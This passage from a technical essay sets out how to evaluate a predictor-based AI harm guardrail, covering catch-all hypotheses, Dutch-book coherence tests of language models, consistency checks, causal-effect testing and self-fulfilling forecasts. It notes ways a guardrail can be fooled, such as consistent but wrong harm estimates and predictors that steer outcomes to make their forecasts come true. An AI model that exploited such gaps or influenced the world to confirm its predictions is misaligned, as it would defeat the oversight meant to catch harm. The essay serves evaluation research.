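One response is to add a "catch-all" hypothesis, which says that none of the listed theories is true. Bayes' rule then needs a prior probability for the catch-all, which can be assigned, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the catch-all is true. That likelihood is the average probability of the data under all the theories nobody has thought of, weighted by how plausible each one is, and nobody knows those theories or their weights.

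In the coin example, suppose the catch-all has a prior of 1%. If it means that the coin has some other fixed bias, with every bias equally likely, 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses will raise its posterior almost to 100%. If it means that heads and tails strictly alternate, two heads in a row will reduce its posterior to zero. Either choice turns the catch-all into an ordinary theory and leaves out other possible theories.

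The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested avoiding the problem by comparing only the theories we have, because the catch-all's likelihood cancels when we take the ratio of two posteriors. That ratio is enough to choose between two explanations, but a guardrail needs the probability of harm itself. If the named theories give harm a 1% chance and the catch-all has a posterior of 10%, the total probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. That range spans 2.6 units of log-odds, more than the guardrail threshold of 1 used in earlier examples.

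The scientist AI's prior covers every theory that its programs can express, so in principle it needs no catch-all hypothesis. But with limited computation, some of those theories may not affect its answers, and nobody can tell from the answers how much probability those theories should have had.

### Estimating what is missing

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance of seeing something new. Suppose investigators classify the causes of 1,000 laboratory accidents and find 30 causes that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next accident will have a cause not yet on the list at 30/1,000, or 3%. This is because if we treat each of the 1,000 accidents in turn as the latest one, its cause would have been new in 30 cases.

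The estimate assumes that accidents are independent draws from a fixed set of causes with fixed probabilities. A new technology that introduces new causes breaks this assumption. The estimate also gives only the chance of a new cause and doesn't measure severity, so nearly all the catastrophic accidents could be in that 3%.

Scientific theories fit these assumptions badly. Scientists build each theory partly in response to earlier ones, so theories aren't independent draws. The estimate also depends on how one groups them. If every theory counts as its own kind, each kind has occurred once, and the estimated chance that the next theory will be of a new kind is 100%. Broader groups give a lower estimate, and the method provides no way to determine which grouping is right.

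### Withholding a theory

Evaluators could test a system's handling of missing theories by withholding one that scientists later accepted. In the early 1980s, for example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium, when most doctors blamed acid and stress. Evaluators could train a copy of the system only on records from before 1980 and then ask:

1. Does the Explainer propose an infection as a cause of ulcers?
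2. If the evaluators write that theory out, what probability does the Predictor give it?
3. What probability does the Predictor give to later findings, such as that antibiotics help prevent ulcers from returning?

The third question matters most for a guardrail. A system might never propose the bacterium but still assign a reasonable probability to antibiotics working. If it assigned that result a probability of one in a million, it would have reserved almost no probability for a theory it was missing.

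The test should also include ideas that failed, such as polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out in the early 1970s to be contaminated water. Otherwise, a system could do well by giving every strange idea a high probability. Evaluators could again compare the system's answers with a constant forecast, here the share of ideas in the test that succeeded.

Some researchers have run or proposed tests of this kind. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a simple language model on materials science abstracts published before a series of cutoff dates. It ranked materials that nobody had yet studied for turning heat into electricity. Scientists were about eight times as likely to study one of its top 50 choices within five years as to study a randomly chosen unstudied material. This shows that old texts can contain clues to later discoveries, but the model was finding new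 examples of a known property, not a new theory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the harder test of training an AI on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Leaked answers and hindsight can spoil these tests, as they can any forecasting test on past events. Even a question's modern wording can reveal the answer, and evaluators may choose cases where the early clues now look obvious. There are also few major changes of theory to test, and there is much less text from before 1911 than from today.

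Evaluators could run many more trials in invented worlds. They could train a copy of the model on villages where witnesses always report independently, then test it on villages where some witnesses repeat what others say. They could count how often the model proposes that witnesses are repeating each other, and check whether its confidence falls when reports match too closely to be independent. The test can include only theories the evaluators have thought of, so it may be easier than the real problem.

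## What can consistency between answers show when no outcome is known?

If a predictor gives a 70% chance that a chemical plant will have a serious accident by 2050 and a 50% chance that it won't, we can tell without waiting until 2050 that at least one of those answers is wrong. Checks like this test coherence, meaning whether a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability, whatever the facts are.

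### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A bettor can buy or sell any of the tickets at those prices. A set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that, for any finite set of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution fits them.

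*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a language model's forecasts of a share's daily return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. If tickets are priced at these probabilities, a bettor can buy one on each narrow range, sell one on the wide range, and profit whatever the return turns out to be.

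| Return | Ticket on −1 to 0 | Ticket on 0 to 1 | Sold ticket on −1 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Anything else | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

The three bets have a total stake of 3, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.0111 per unit staked.

One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If the probabilities fit some distribution, each ticket costs its average payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an average profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every case. The proof of the other half represents each possible outcome as a list of ones and zeros that records which events happened. The coherent sets of probabilities are the weighted averages of these lists. If the stated probabilities aren't among those averages, a flat boundary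 separates the two, and the slope of that boundary gives stakes that guarantee a profit.

Andrews and Sarkar find the most profitable bets with a linear programme, which maximises the profit in the worst outcome by adjusting how much is staked on or against each event. The stakes can add up to at most 1. The maximum profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the example, it is enough to raise the probabilities of the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lower that of the wide one by 0.0111.

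The true probabilities are coherent, so at least one of the model's answers must be wrong by 0.0111 or more. The exact posterior is coherent too, so at least one answer must differ from it by at least that much. The failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong, and the actual errors could be far larger. The check also depends on the evaluators correctly identifying how the questions are logically related. If one question counts minor accidents and the other doesn't, the answers may only appear to conflict.

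### Incoherence in language models

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews had proposed using de Finetti's result to evaluate and train language models. Andrews and Sarkar's experiment covered 15 models and 100 stock-days, each pairing one share with one date in late 2025. The models received the share's previous 60 daily returns and estimated the probabilities of 14 events, all built from four ranges for the next day's return. Each question went to a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

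The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Memorization may explain some of this correlation, because several models' training data extended past the test dates, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent.

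In further tests by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of the questions, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. The incoherence increased, in some cases tenfold, when the user added irrelevant remarks, such as having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. One of the largest increases came when the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such a remark can pull the estimates for both an event and its opposite towards 70%, although the two must add up to 100%.

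When the model received all 14 questions together, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. It could apply the rules of probability when it saw the related questions together, but its separate answers didn't come from one fixed set of probabilities. Evaluators who want to know whether a predictor has a single world model should therefore ask related questions separately.

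The method works equally well for distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

### Coherence and accuracy

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models, using questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles. For six of the checks, the table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

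| Check | What should hold | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
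| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional check had a correlation above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. Some of the correlation arises because better models do better at everything. Error rates on university-level exam questions correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the ten checks together were only slightly more informative than an ordinary exam.

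Paleka and colleagues then adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy some of the checks. This made the forecasts more consistent on those checks, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the others. The chemical plant example shows why accuracy improves little. The closest coherent pair to 70% and 50% is 60% and 40%. If the accident happens, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.34 to 0.32, and if it doesn't, the sum falls from 0.74 to 0.72. The improvement is guaranteed but small, because the adjustment uses no information about accidents. If the accident happens, the forecast of the accident itself is worse, because it dropped from 70% to 60%.

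More recent results are similar. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of reconciling related forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with access to news.

| Method | Change in violations | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −100% | −2.8% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile them, without special training | −100% | +4.0% |
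| Train a small model to reconcile them, using the reasoning behind each forecast | −82% to −90% | −9.3% |

The most accurate method left some violations in place. Its training also used known outcomes, and its improvement fell to 2.7% without the reasoning. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from combining evidence the model had found for different questions, rather than from consistency itself.

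Training a model for accuracy may improve its consistency more than training it for consistency improves its accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced its violations of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, though the model became worse at negation. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a forum post about preliminary experiments, also found that training on forecasting outcomes improved consistency, while training for consistency didn't improve forecasting accuracy.

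Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers will be able to test the hypothesis that consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

The choice of measure matters for rare harms. Suppose a predictor gives a 0.1% probability that an action will cause harm and a 98.9% probability that it won't. The second answer implies a 1.1% risk, which is 2.4 higher than 0.1% on the log-odds scale used by the scientist AI's guardrail. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives a profit of 0.005, the same as for answers of 50% and 49%. One of Paleka and colleagues' measures, which assumes bets based on the logarithmic score, gives a violation about 50 times larger for the rare harm than for the 50% and 49% answers.

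### Predictable revisions

Coherence also limits how probabilities can change over time. Under the martingale property, a Bayesian forecaster's current probability for an event must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might assign later, weighted by how likely each one is. A forecaster who expects, on average, to assign the event a higher probability tomorrow should therefore already assign it a higher probability today.

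For example, the toy forecaster of Montreal's winters starts with a 20% probability for the mild theory. The next record has an 8% chance of showing rain, which would raise this probability to 50%, and a 92% chance of not showing rain, which would lower it to 17.4%. The weighted average is 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 17.4% = 20%, the same as the starting probability, because the small chance of a large rise offsets the likely small fall.

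*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this property on six language models as they reasoned step by step. Another model estimated the probability expressed at each step. The paper then fitted a straight line to predict each change in probability from the probability before it. For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

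The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions from an internet forum. On forecasting questions, steeper slopes were associated with worse Brier scores.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. Five newer models chose chemistry and biology experiments, received the results, and changed their probabilities too much in response. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because He and colleagues mainly studied how models revise their views while reasoning, not how they respond to new experimental results.

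Akke and colleagues also found that errors in the readings of a model's probability bias the test toward a negative slope. If one reading is too high by chance, the next will usually be lower even if nothing has changed. In a simulation, a perfect Bayesian with noisy readings had a slope of −0.035. Using the reading before the current one to estimate the slope brought it back to about zero, because the error in that earlier reading doesn't affect the later change. The models still overreacted after this correction. Noise can't explain He and colleagues' result either, because it would have lowered their positive slopes.

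Another difficulty is that the martingale property holds only under the forecaster's own probabilities. An observer who knows that the mild theory is true can predict that the toy forecaster will tend to move towards it. Suppose a model starts with 60% for events that happen 80% of the time and 40% for events that happen 20% of the time. Good evidence should push its estimates further apart, which gives a positive slope even if every revision is correct. A nonzero slope can therefore come from poor starting probabilities as well as poor revisions.

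Evaluators can avoid some of these problems if the predictor accepts a context, as the scientist AI would. They can ask for the probability of a statement, the probability of each possible next record, and the probability of the statement given each record. They then check that the average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each record, equals the statement's original probability. This is the expected evidence check from the table above, and it needs no new data. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model that generates a series of answers to the same question. The model's probabilities shouldn't shift systematically as its own answers accumulate.

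### Checking what a question means to the predictor

All these checks depend on the predictor interpreting questions as the evaluators intend. Bengio and colleagues call the required property semantic coverage. A predictor has it if it confidently rules out the intended reading of a statement only when the data logically exclude it. Any remaining doubt about the meaning should appear as uncertainty in the answer.

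For example, "this procedure is harmful" could mean harmful to the chemist or harmful to the neighbours. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% for the chemist and 40% for the neighbours. A predictor that gives both readings equal weight should return 20.5%. One that uses only the first reading returns 1%, which could be disastrous if the user meant the second.

Bengio and colleagues assume that enough data and computation will produce semantic coverage, and propose testing this with pairs of closely related statements. The table shows their tests applied to the statement "It rained in Montreal yesterday".

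| Test | Second statement | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Montreal had rain yesterday" | The probabilities are equal |
| Translation | "Il a plu hier à Montréal" | The probabilities are equal |
| Entailment | "It rained in Canada yesterday" | The second probability is at least as high |
| Contradiction | "Montreal was completely dry yesterday" | The probabilities add up to at most 1 |
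| Fact against claim | "A newspaper reported that it rained in Montreal yesterday" | Either probability can be higher |

Evaluators can score every test except the last using only the rules of probability. The last test needs cases where they know the answer. For instance, the predictor should assign a probability near 1 to the Flat Earth Society having said that the Earth accelerates upward, and a probability near 0 to the Earth actually doing so. Evaluators can also add evidence that the newspaper invents its weather reports, which should lower the predicted probability of rain but not the probability that the newspaper printed the report. Bengio and colleagues recommend including subjects on which the training data consist mostly of people's claims, because the predictor is most likely to confuse what people say with what is true on those subjects.

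A predictor that misinterprets every statement in the same way can pass most of these tests. Suppose it treats "X is true" as "a well-informed expert would accept X". Its answers will agree across paraphrases and translations, and experts usually accept what follows from their views. The misinterpretation affects the answers only where experts are wrong or undecided, and evaluators may not know the truth on those questions either. Bengio and colleagues expect training to discourage such misinterpretations, because a wrong interpretation should explain the related records less well as a whole. But they acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of making a system's answers reflect the information it has learned.

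### The limits of coherence checks

Answers can be consistent in pairs but inconsistent as a set. For example, three laboratories each test a sample for a toxin and report either "present" or "absent". A predictor gives a 90% chance that laboratories A and B will disagree, and the same for B and C and for A and C. Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three together are not. At least two laboratories must give the same report, so at most two of the three pairs can disagree. If the predictor pays $0.90 for a ticket on each disagreement, and each winning ticket pays $1, the seller collects $2.70 and pays out at most $2.

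Andrews and Sarkar's linear programme would detect this because it considers all the answers together, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of days. Their four ranges allow 4 possible outcomes for one day, 256 for four days and about a trillion for 20 days. Shortcuts exist for some problems, but no known method is fast for every set of statements. Evaluators of a general predictor can therefore check only small groups of related questions.

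No real predictor could be fully coherent, because it would have to recognise every logical consequence of what it knows. For instance, if a predictor gives each possible value of the trillionth digit of pi a probability of one in ten, anyone who has calculated that digit can bet against it and be certain to win money. Bengio and colleagues accept that their Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution. Evaluators should therefore expect some inconsistencies, and check how large they are and whether they affect estimates of harm.

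Training can make passed checks less informative. The scientist AI is trained to remove inconsistencies, so good results on the kinds of check used in training would be unsurprising. A predictor might also find an easy way to pass. Paleka and colleagues point out that always answering 50% satisfies the paraphrase, negation and expected evidence checks. They suggest using a second system to search for checks the predictor will fail. Evaluators could also keep whole types of check out of training, as they do with held-out questions.

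A predictor could pass every possible consistency check and still be badly wrong, like Kadane's coherent forecaster who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day. A less obvious error could defeat a guardrail. Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 10%, but the predictor's world model underestimates what people can do with such answers, so it estimates a rise from 1% to only 1.5%. The log-odds then rise by 0.4 instead of 2.4, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 releases the answer. Consistency checks would miss this error if the predictor made the same mistake in every related question, because its answers would all agree.

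## How can causal and counterfactual predictions be tested?

The scientist AI's guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability of harm if it doesn't. Estimating these probabilities requires predicting the effects of an action, which a predictor may be unable to do even if it is very good at forecasting what people will observe.

Suppose a laboratory has a fume extractor that chemists can switch on before a procedure. An observational question asks how often accidents happen when the extractor is on. An interventional question asks how often they would happen if the manager ordered everyone to switch it on. A counterfactual question asks whether last Tuesday's accident, which happened with the extractor off, would have happened with it on.

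| Procedures | Accidents with extractor off | Accidents with extractor on | How often chemists switch it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous (half of all procedures) | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Mild (the other half) | 2% | 1% | 10% |

The extractor halves the risk of every procedure. Accidents would happen in 11% of procedures if it were always off and 5.5% if it were always on, so turning it on lowers the log-odds of an accident by 0.75. But chemists use it mainly for hazardous procedures, so accidents happen in 9.1% of procedures with the extractor on and 3.8% of those with it off. A predictor that returns these two observed rates is perfectly calibrated and scores better than a constant forecast. If the manager took the difference between them as the effect of the switch, the extractor would seem to raise the log-odds by 0.93.

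A predictor that also knew the type of procedure could work out the right answer. But chemists may be reacting to something nobody recorded, such as an odd smell, and then more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

### Held-out experiments

In a randomised experiment, a coin toss determines whether the extractor is on, so both groups contain the same mix of procedures on average. The difference between their accident rates estimates the extractor's effect. Evaluators can test interventional predictions by having the predictor forecast the results of experiments it has never seen. They need to hold out whole experiments, because a predictor trained on some of an experiment's participants can copy the effect from that data.

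Evaluators should also score the predicted effect itself, because an effect of five percentage points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002, as Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*. They trained four language models on a fifth of the participants in a Swedish vaccination trial and tested them on others. The forecasts for individuals were well calibrated, and their squared error was 15–17% lower than that of a forecast based on each group's vaccination rate. But the models estimated that a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, close to the 1.6 in their training sample. The effect among the held-out participants was 4.7 points.

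Even that comparison is uncertain, because the trial measured the effects imprecisely. Across its five treatments, the models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 points for a forecast that no treatment had any effect. The trial was too small to tell whether the models had learned anything about the effects. When about half the participants in each group vaccinate, measuring an effect with a standard error of one point requires 5,000 people per group.

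### Job training

Economists have compared causal methods with experiments since the 1980s. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work programme in the United States gave job training to randomly chosen applicants. Robert LaLonde (1986) replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys, applied the standard statistical methods of the time, and found that many of these methods failed to reproduce the experimental result.

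*A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) analyses a widely used version of the data. The 185 trainees earned $1,794 more in 1978 than the 260 controls, with a 95% interval from $479 to $3,110. The same trainees earned about $8,500 less than a comparison group of 15,992 people from the Current Population Survey, because the programme had recruited people with poor job prospects. Reweighting the survey respondents to resemble the trainees in age, education, past earnings and other characteristics gave an estimated effect of $1,713.

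Imbens and Xu (2024) conclude in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that nonexperimental methods can sometimes reproduce experimental results, and that economists now have better tools for judging when. One such tool is a placebo test, which estimates the "effect" of training on what people earned before the training began. If the estimate isn't close to zero, the trained and untrained groups still differ in some way the method hasn't corrected for.

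However, *Labour by Design* (2022) notes that LaLonde also found that researchers may not be able to tell from the data alone which comparison group or method to use. The estimate of $1,713 looks good because it is close to the experimental result of $1,794. Economists have also used these data for so long that a new method's success on them is weak evidence, much like a correct "forecast" of a famous past event.

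### Gene perturbations

Biologists can run many more experiments, in which they make a gene more or less active in a batch of cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested whether deep networks, several of them already trained on data from millions of cells, could predict the results.

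One data set covered 100 genes activated separately and 124 pairs activated together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other pairs. Every network had a substantially larger error than a baseline that added up the changes caused by each gene alone. The networks were also no better at identifying pairs with surprising joint effects than a baseline that always predicted no change.

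For genes not perturbed in the training data, no network consistently made better predictions than simply using the average response to the training perturbations. The most accurate method was a linear model first trained on perturbations in another type of cell. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cell data helped only slightly. This fits the fume extractor example, where records of normal use didn't reveal the effect of the switch. However, the study covered only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines.

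Since then, researchers have disagreed about how to score these predictions. Some genes respond to almost every perturbation, so a model can score well by learning which genes those are. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) therefore also tests whether models can tell which perturbations affect a given gene. Deep networks do better on some newer measures, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the question as unsettled.

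A recent model, described in *OCCAM* (2026), distinguished perturbations better than four other deep networks and four simple baselines. But it came first in only 5 of 12 comparisons that included the baselines. In one cell type, the five networks' average errors in predicting gene activity were between 0.14 and 0.20, while predicting no change gave an average error of 0.014.

### Experiments on people

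Language models have done better at predicting social-science experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The model received descriptions of imaginary participants and the text that one group in the experiment had read, then predicted how those participants would respond. The predicted effect was the difference between the groups' average simulated responses. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

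The 2026 *Nature* version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization of published results can't fully explain it.

But a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with actual effects of 1, 2 and 3. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, the economist Steve Bickley notes that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Halving them would help with similar experiments, but other kinds might need a different correction. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) adds that correlations were low for field experiments and for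 differences in effect between demographic groups.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on past experiments can't guarantee unbiased predictions for a new one. It cites a study of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human results weren't significant. A model that predicts an effect almost everywhere will reproduce most real effects, so evaluators should include experiments that found no significant effect.

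Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether realistic simulated responses lead to accurate estimates of treatment effects. They used three small language models and data from an experiment with 11 climate-related interventions and 59,508 participants in 62 countries. On a 100-point scale, the models' average error for individual responses was 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 to 24 for two simple regressions. But their average error for treatment effects was about 9 points, twice that of the regressions.

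Li and Ji then chose the prompt that gave the most realistic responses in the control group. This increased the error in the predicted effect for eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Larger models may do better, but choosing between them by the realism of their responses could cause the same problem.

Researchers who can run a small experiment can use it to correct a model's simulated responses. This avoids bias under explicit assumptions, even if the model is poor. In Batistoni and colleagues' Swedish trial, the method added as much precision as recruiting up to 15% more participants would have, but a regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination was almost as useful.

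### Has the network learned the mechanism?

A predictor can forecast the results of familiar experiments by analogy and still fail when someone takes a new kind of action. Modelling the mechanism would help it generalise, so some researchers test directly whether predictors do this.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns. If a network has learned the map, it should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same junction on the way to the same destination. The networks often allowed different ones. The maps the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained many streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced occasional detours, networks trained on efficient routes often failed to reach the destination. A network trained on random routes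 reached it much more often.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks extend a small amount of new data, which can reveal what they have learned. They trained a network to predict planetary orbits, which it did accurately, then gave it examples of gravitational forces. If it had learned Newton's law, it should have extended the examples according to that law. Instead, its predicted forces followed no sensible law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

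These results don't rule out that the networks had learned a mechanism. Kepler's laws describe orbits without reference to forces, so a network could predict orbits well without learning Newton's law. The additional training might also have failed to use something the network had already learned. With the taxi routes, a few wrong turns could have added many false streets to the reconstructed maps. Vafa and colleagues checked this by adding random errors to routes from the true map, and the map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan than the ones from the networks' routes.

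Other experiments found mechanisms inside networks. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they edited that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited position. Yet in Vafa and colleagues' 2025 tests, Othello networks generalized from new data mainly according to which moves were legal, not the full position. A network may therefore represent a mechanism without using it for a new task.

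Evaluators could run a similar test to the detour test on a general predictor without access to its internal activity. They would change a familiar situation so that the usual pattern no longer holds, then check whether the predictions change correctly.

### Two worlds that no experiment can tell apart

Even a perfect experiment can't settle every counterfactual question. Suppose half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. We would see this result if the treatment did nothing, but also if it cured half the patients and kept the other half from recovering.

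| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Would recover either way | 50% | 0% |
| Would recover only with treatment | 0% | 50% |
| Would recover only without treatment | 0% | 50% |
| Wouldn't recover either way | 50% | 0% |
| **Recovery rate with treatment** | 50% | 50% |
| **Recovery rate without treatment** | 50% | 50% |

Suppose Anna took a treatment in an experiment and recovered, and consider two possible worlds, A and B. Without the treatment, she would certainly have recovered in World A and certainly not in World B. The experiment reveals only one of each patient's two possible outcomes, so any set of results is equally likely in both worlds. By Bayes' rule, a predictor that starts by giving each world a probability of 50% will still do so after a million patients. The scientist AI's causal models are detailed enough to answer questions like this, but the answer here would come entirely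 from the prior.

Experiments can still set limits. If a share p₁ of patients recover with treatment and p₀ recover without it, then the share who recover only because of the treatment lies between

max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The lower limit holds because p₁ − p₀ equals the share helped minus the share harmed. The upper limit holds because everyone who was helped would recover with treatment but not without it. In the two-worlds example, the limits are 0% and 50%. With recovery rates of 90% with treatment and 20% without, they are 70% and 80%, so between 78% and 89% of the treated patients who recovered did so because of the treatment.

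Recording more about the patients can narrow the limits. If everyone helped in World B has a certain gene and everyone harmed lacks it, an experiment that records the gene will show that 100% of treated patients with the gene recover and 0% of those without it do. But failing to find such a gene wouldn't show that we live in World A.

Evaluators can reject a counterfactual probability outside these limits, but they can't score one inside them. The guardrail doesn't need counterfactual probabilities, because it only has to predict what would follow from releasing or withholding an answer. An investigator does need them to judge whether a released answer caused an attack. If releasing such answers raises the rate of attacks from 1% to 2%, then between half and all of the attacks that follow a release happened because of it.

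### Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can affect the event it describes. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat each released prediction as an intervention. They write Q̃(y | x) for the probability that the system releases, and require the Predictor to answer questions about what would happen if that probability were set to a value q. A released prediction should then satisfy

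q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where "do" marks an intervention. In other words, the prediction should still be right after people react to it.

More than one forecast can satisfy this condition. Suppose savers will rush to withdraw their money if the published probability of a bank's collapse exceeds 20%, and that this rush would raise the chance of collapse from 5% to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be self-consistent and perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to choose the one that avoids the rush. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the surrounding software, which must use explicit criteria that people can audit.

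Sometimes no published forecast can match the risk that results from publishing it. Suppose a manager will replace a valve if its published risk of failure exceeds 50%, and the true risk is 80% without a replacement and 10% with one. Any forecast up to 50% is too low, and any higher forecast is too high. The design then calls for a nearly consistent value, but even the best choice, 50%, is wrong by 30 points. Both interventional predictions, 80% and 10%, would help the manager more.

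These reactions can make a good predictor look bad. For example, a system may predict that a valve has an 80% chance of failing if it isn't replaced and a 10% chance if it is. The manager replaces the valves that receive this prediction, and only about 10% of them fail. Evaluators should compare that failure rate with the 10% prediction, because the condition for the 80% prediction never occurred.

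Scoring predictions only for released answers can also mislead evaluators when someone else helps decide which answers to release. Suppose the Predictor correctly gives each of 1,000 answers a 5% probability of leading to harm if released, so 50 would lead to harm if all were released. A human reviewer withholds 100 answers, including 40 of those 50. The 900 released answers lead to 10 harms, a rate of 1.1%, so the Predictor appears to overestimate harm more than fourfold. Adjusting its correct estimates to match that rate would lower their log-odds by about 1.5. With a guardrail threshold of 1, this adjustment could release answers that should have been blocked.

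Evaluators can avoid both problems by recording every prediction and deciding at random which ones to release. They could then separately test the Predictor's estimates of what happens if a prediction is released and if it is withheld. Bengio and colleagues suggest something similar for training, using artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes. But their design rules out choosing between versions of the Predictor based on errors made after deployment, because this could favour versions that influence the world to make their predictions come true. Evaluators also couldn't release dangerous answers at random, so they would have to limit the experiment to harmless ones.

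## How are climate and epidemic models tested for conditions not yet observed?

"How many beds will the hospital need this winter?" calls for a forecast, which takes account of everything that might happen. "How many would it need if a new variant of the virus arrived?" calls for a projection, which applies only under a stated scenario. A forecast combines the projections for all the scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is:

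P(Y) = Σ P(s) × P(Y | s).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new variant arrives this winter. A hospital has a 60% chance of running out of beds if the variant arrives and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so the overall forecast is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%. If no variant arrives, the hospital's winter records can be used to test the 5% estimate but not the 60% estimate.

The manager could replace randomly chosen valves and compare the results, but nobody can run one Earth with high emissions and another with low emissions. Modellers instead look for scenarios whose assumptions were close to what happened, or adjust for the difference.

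### Past projections of global warming

A climate projection starts from an assumed path for greenhouse gases and other influences on the Earth's energy balance. Forcing is the change in that balance, measured in watts per square metre. A projection can be wrong because the model miscalculates the climate's response to the forcing, or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed.

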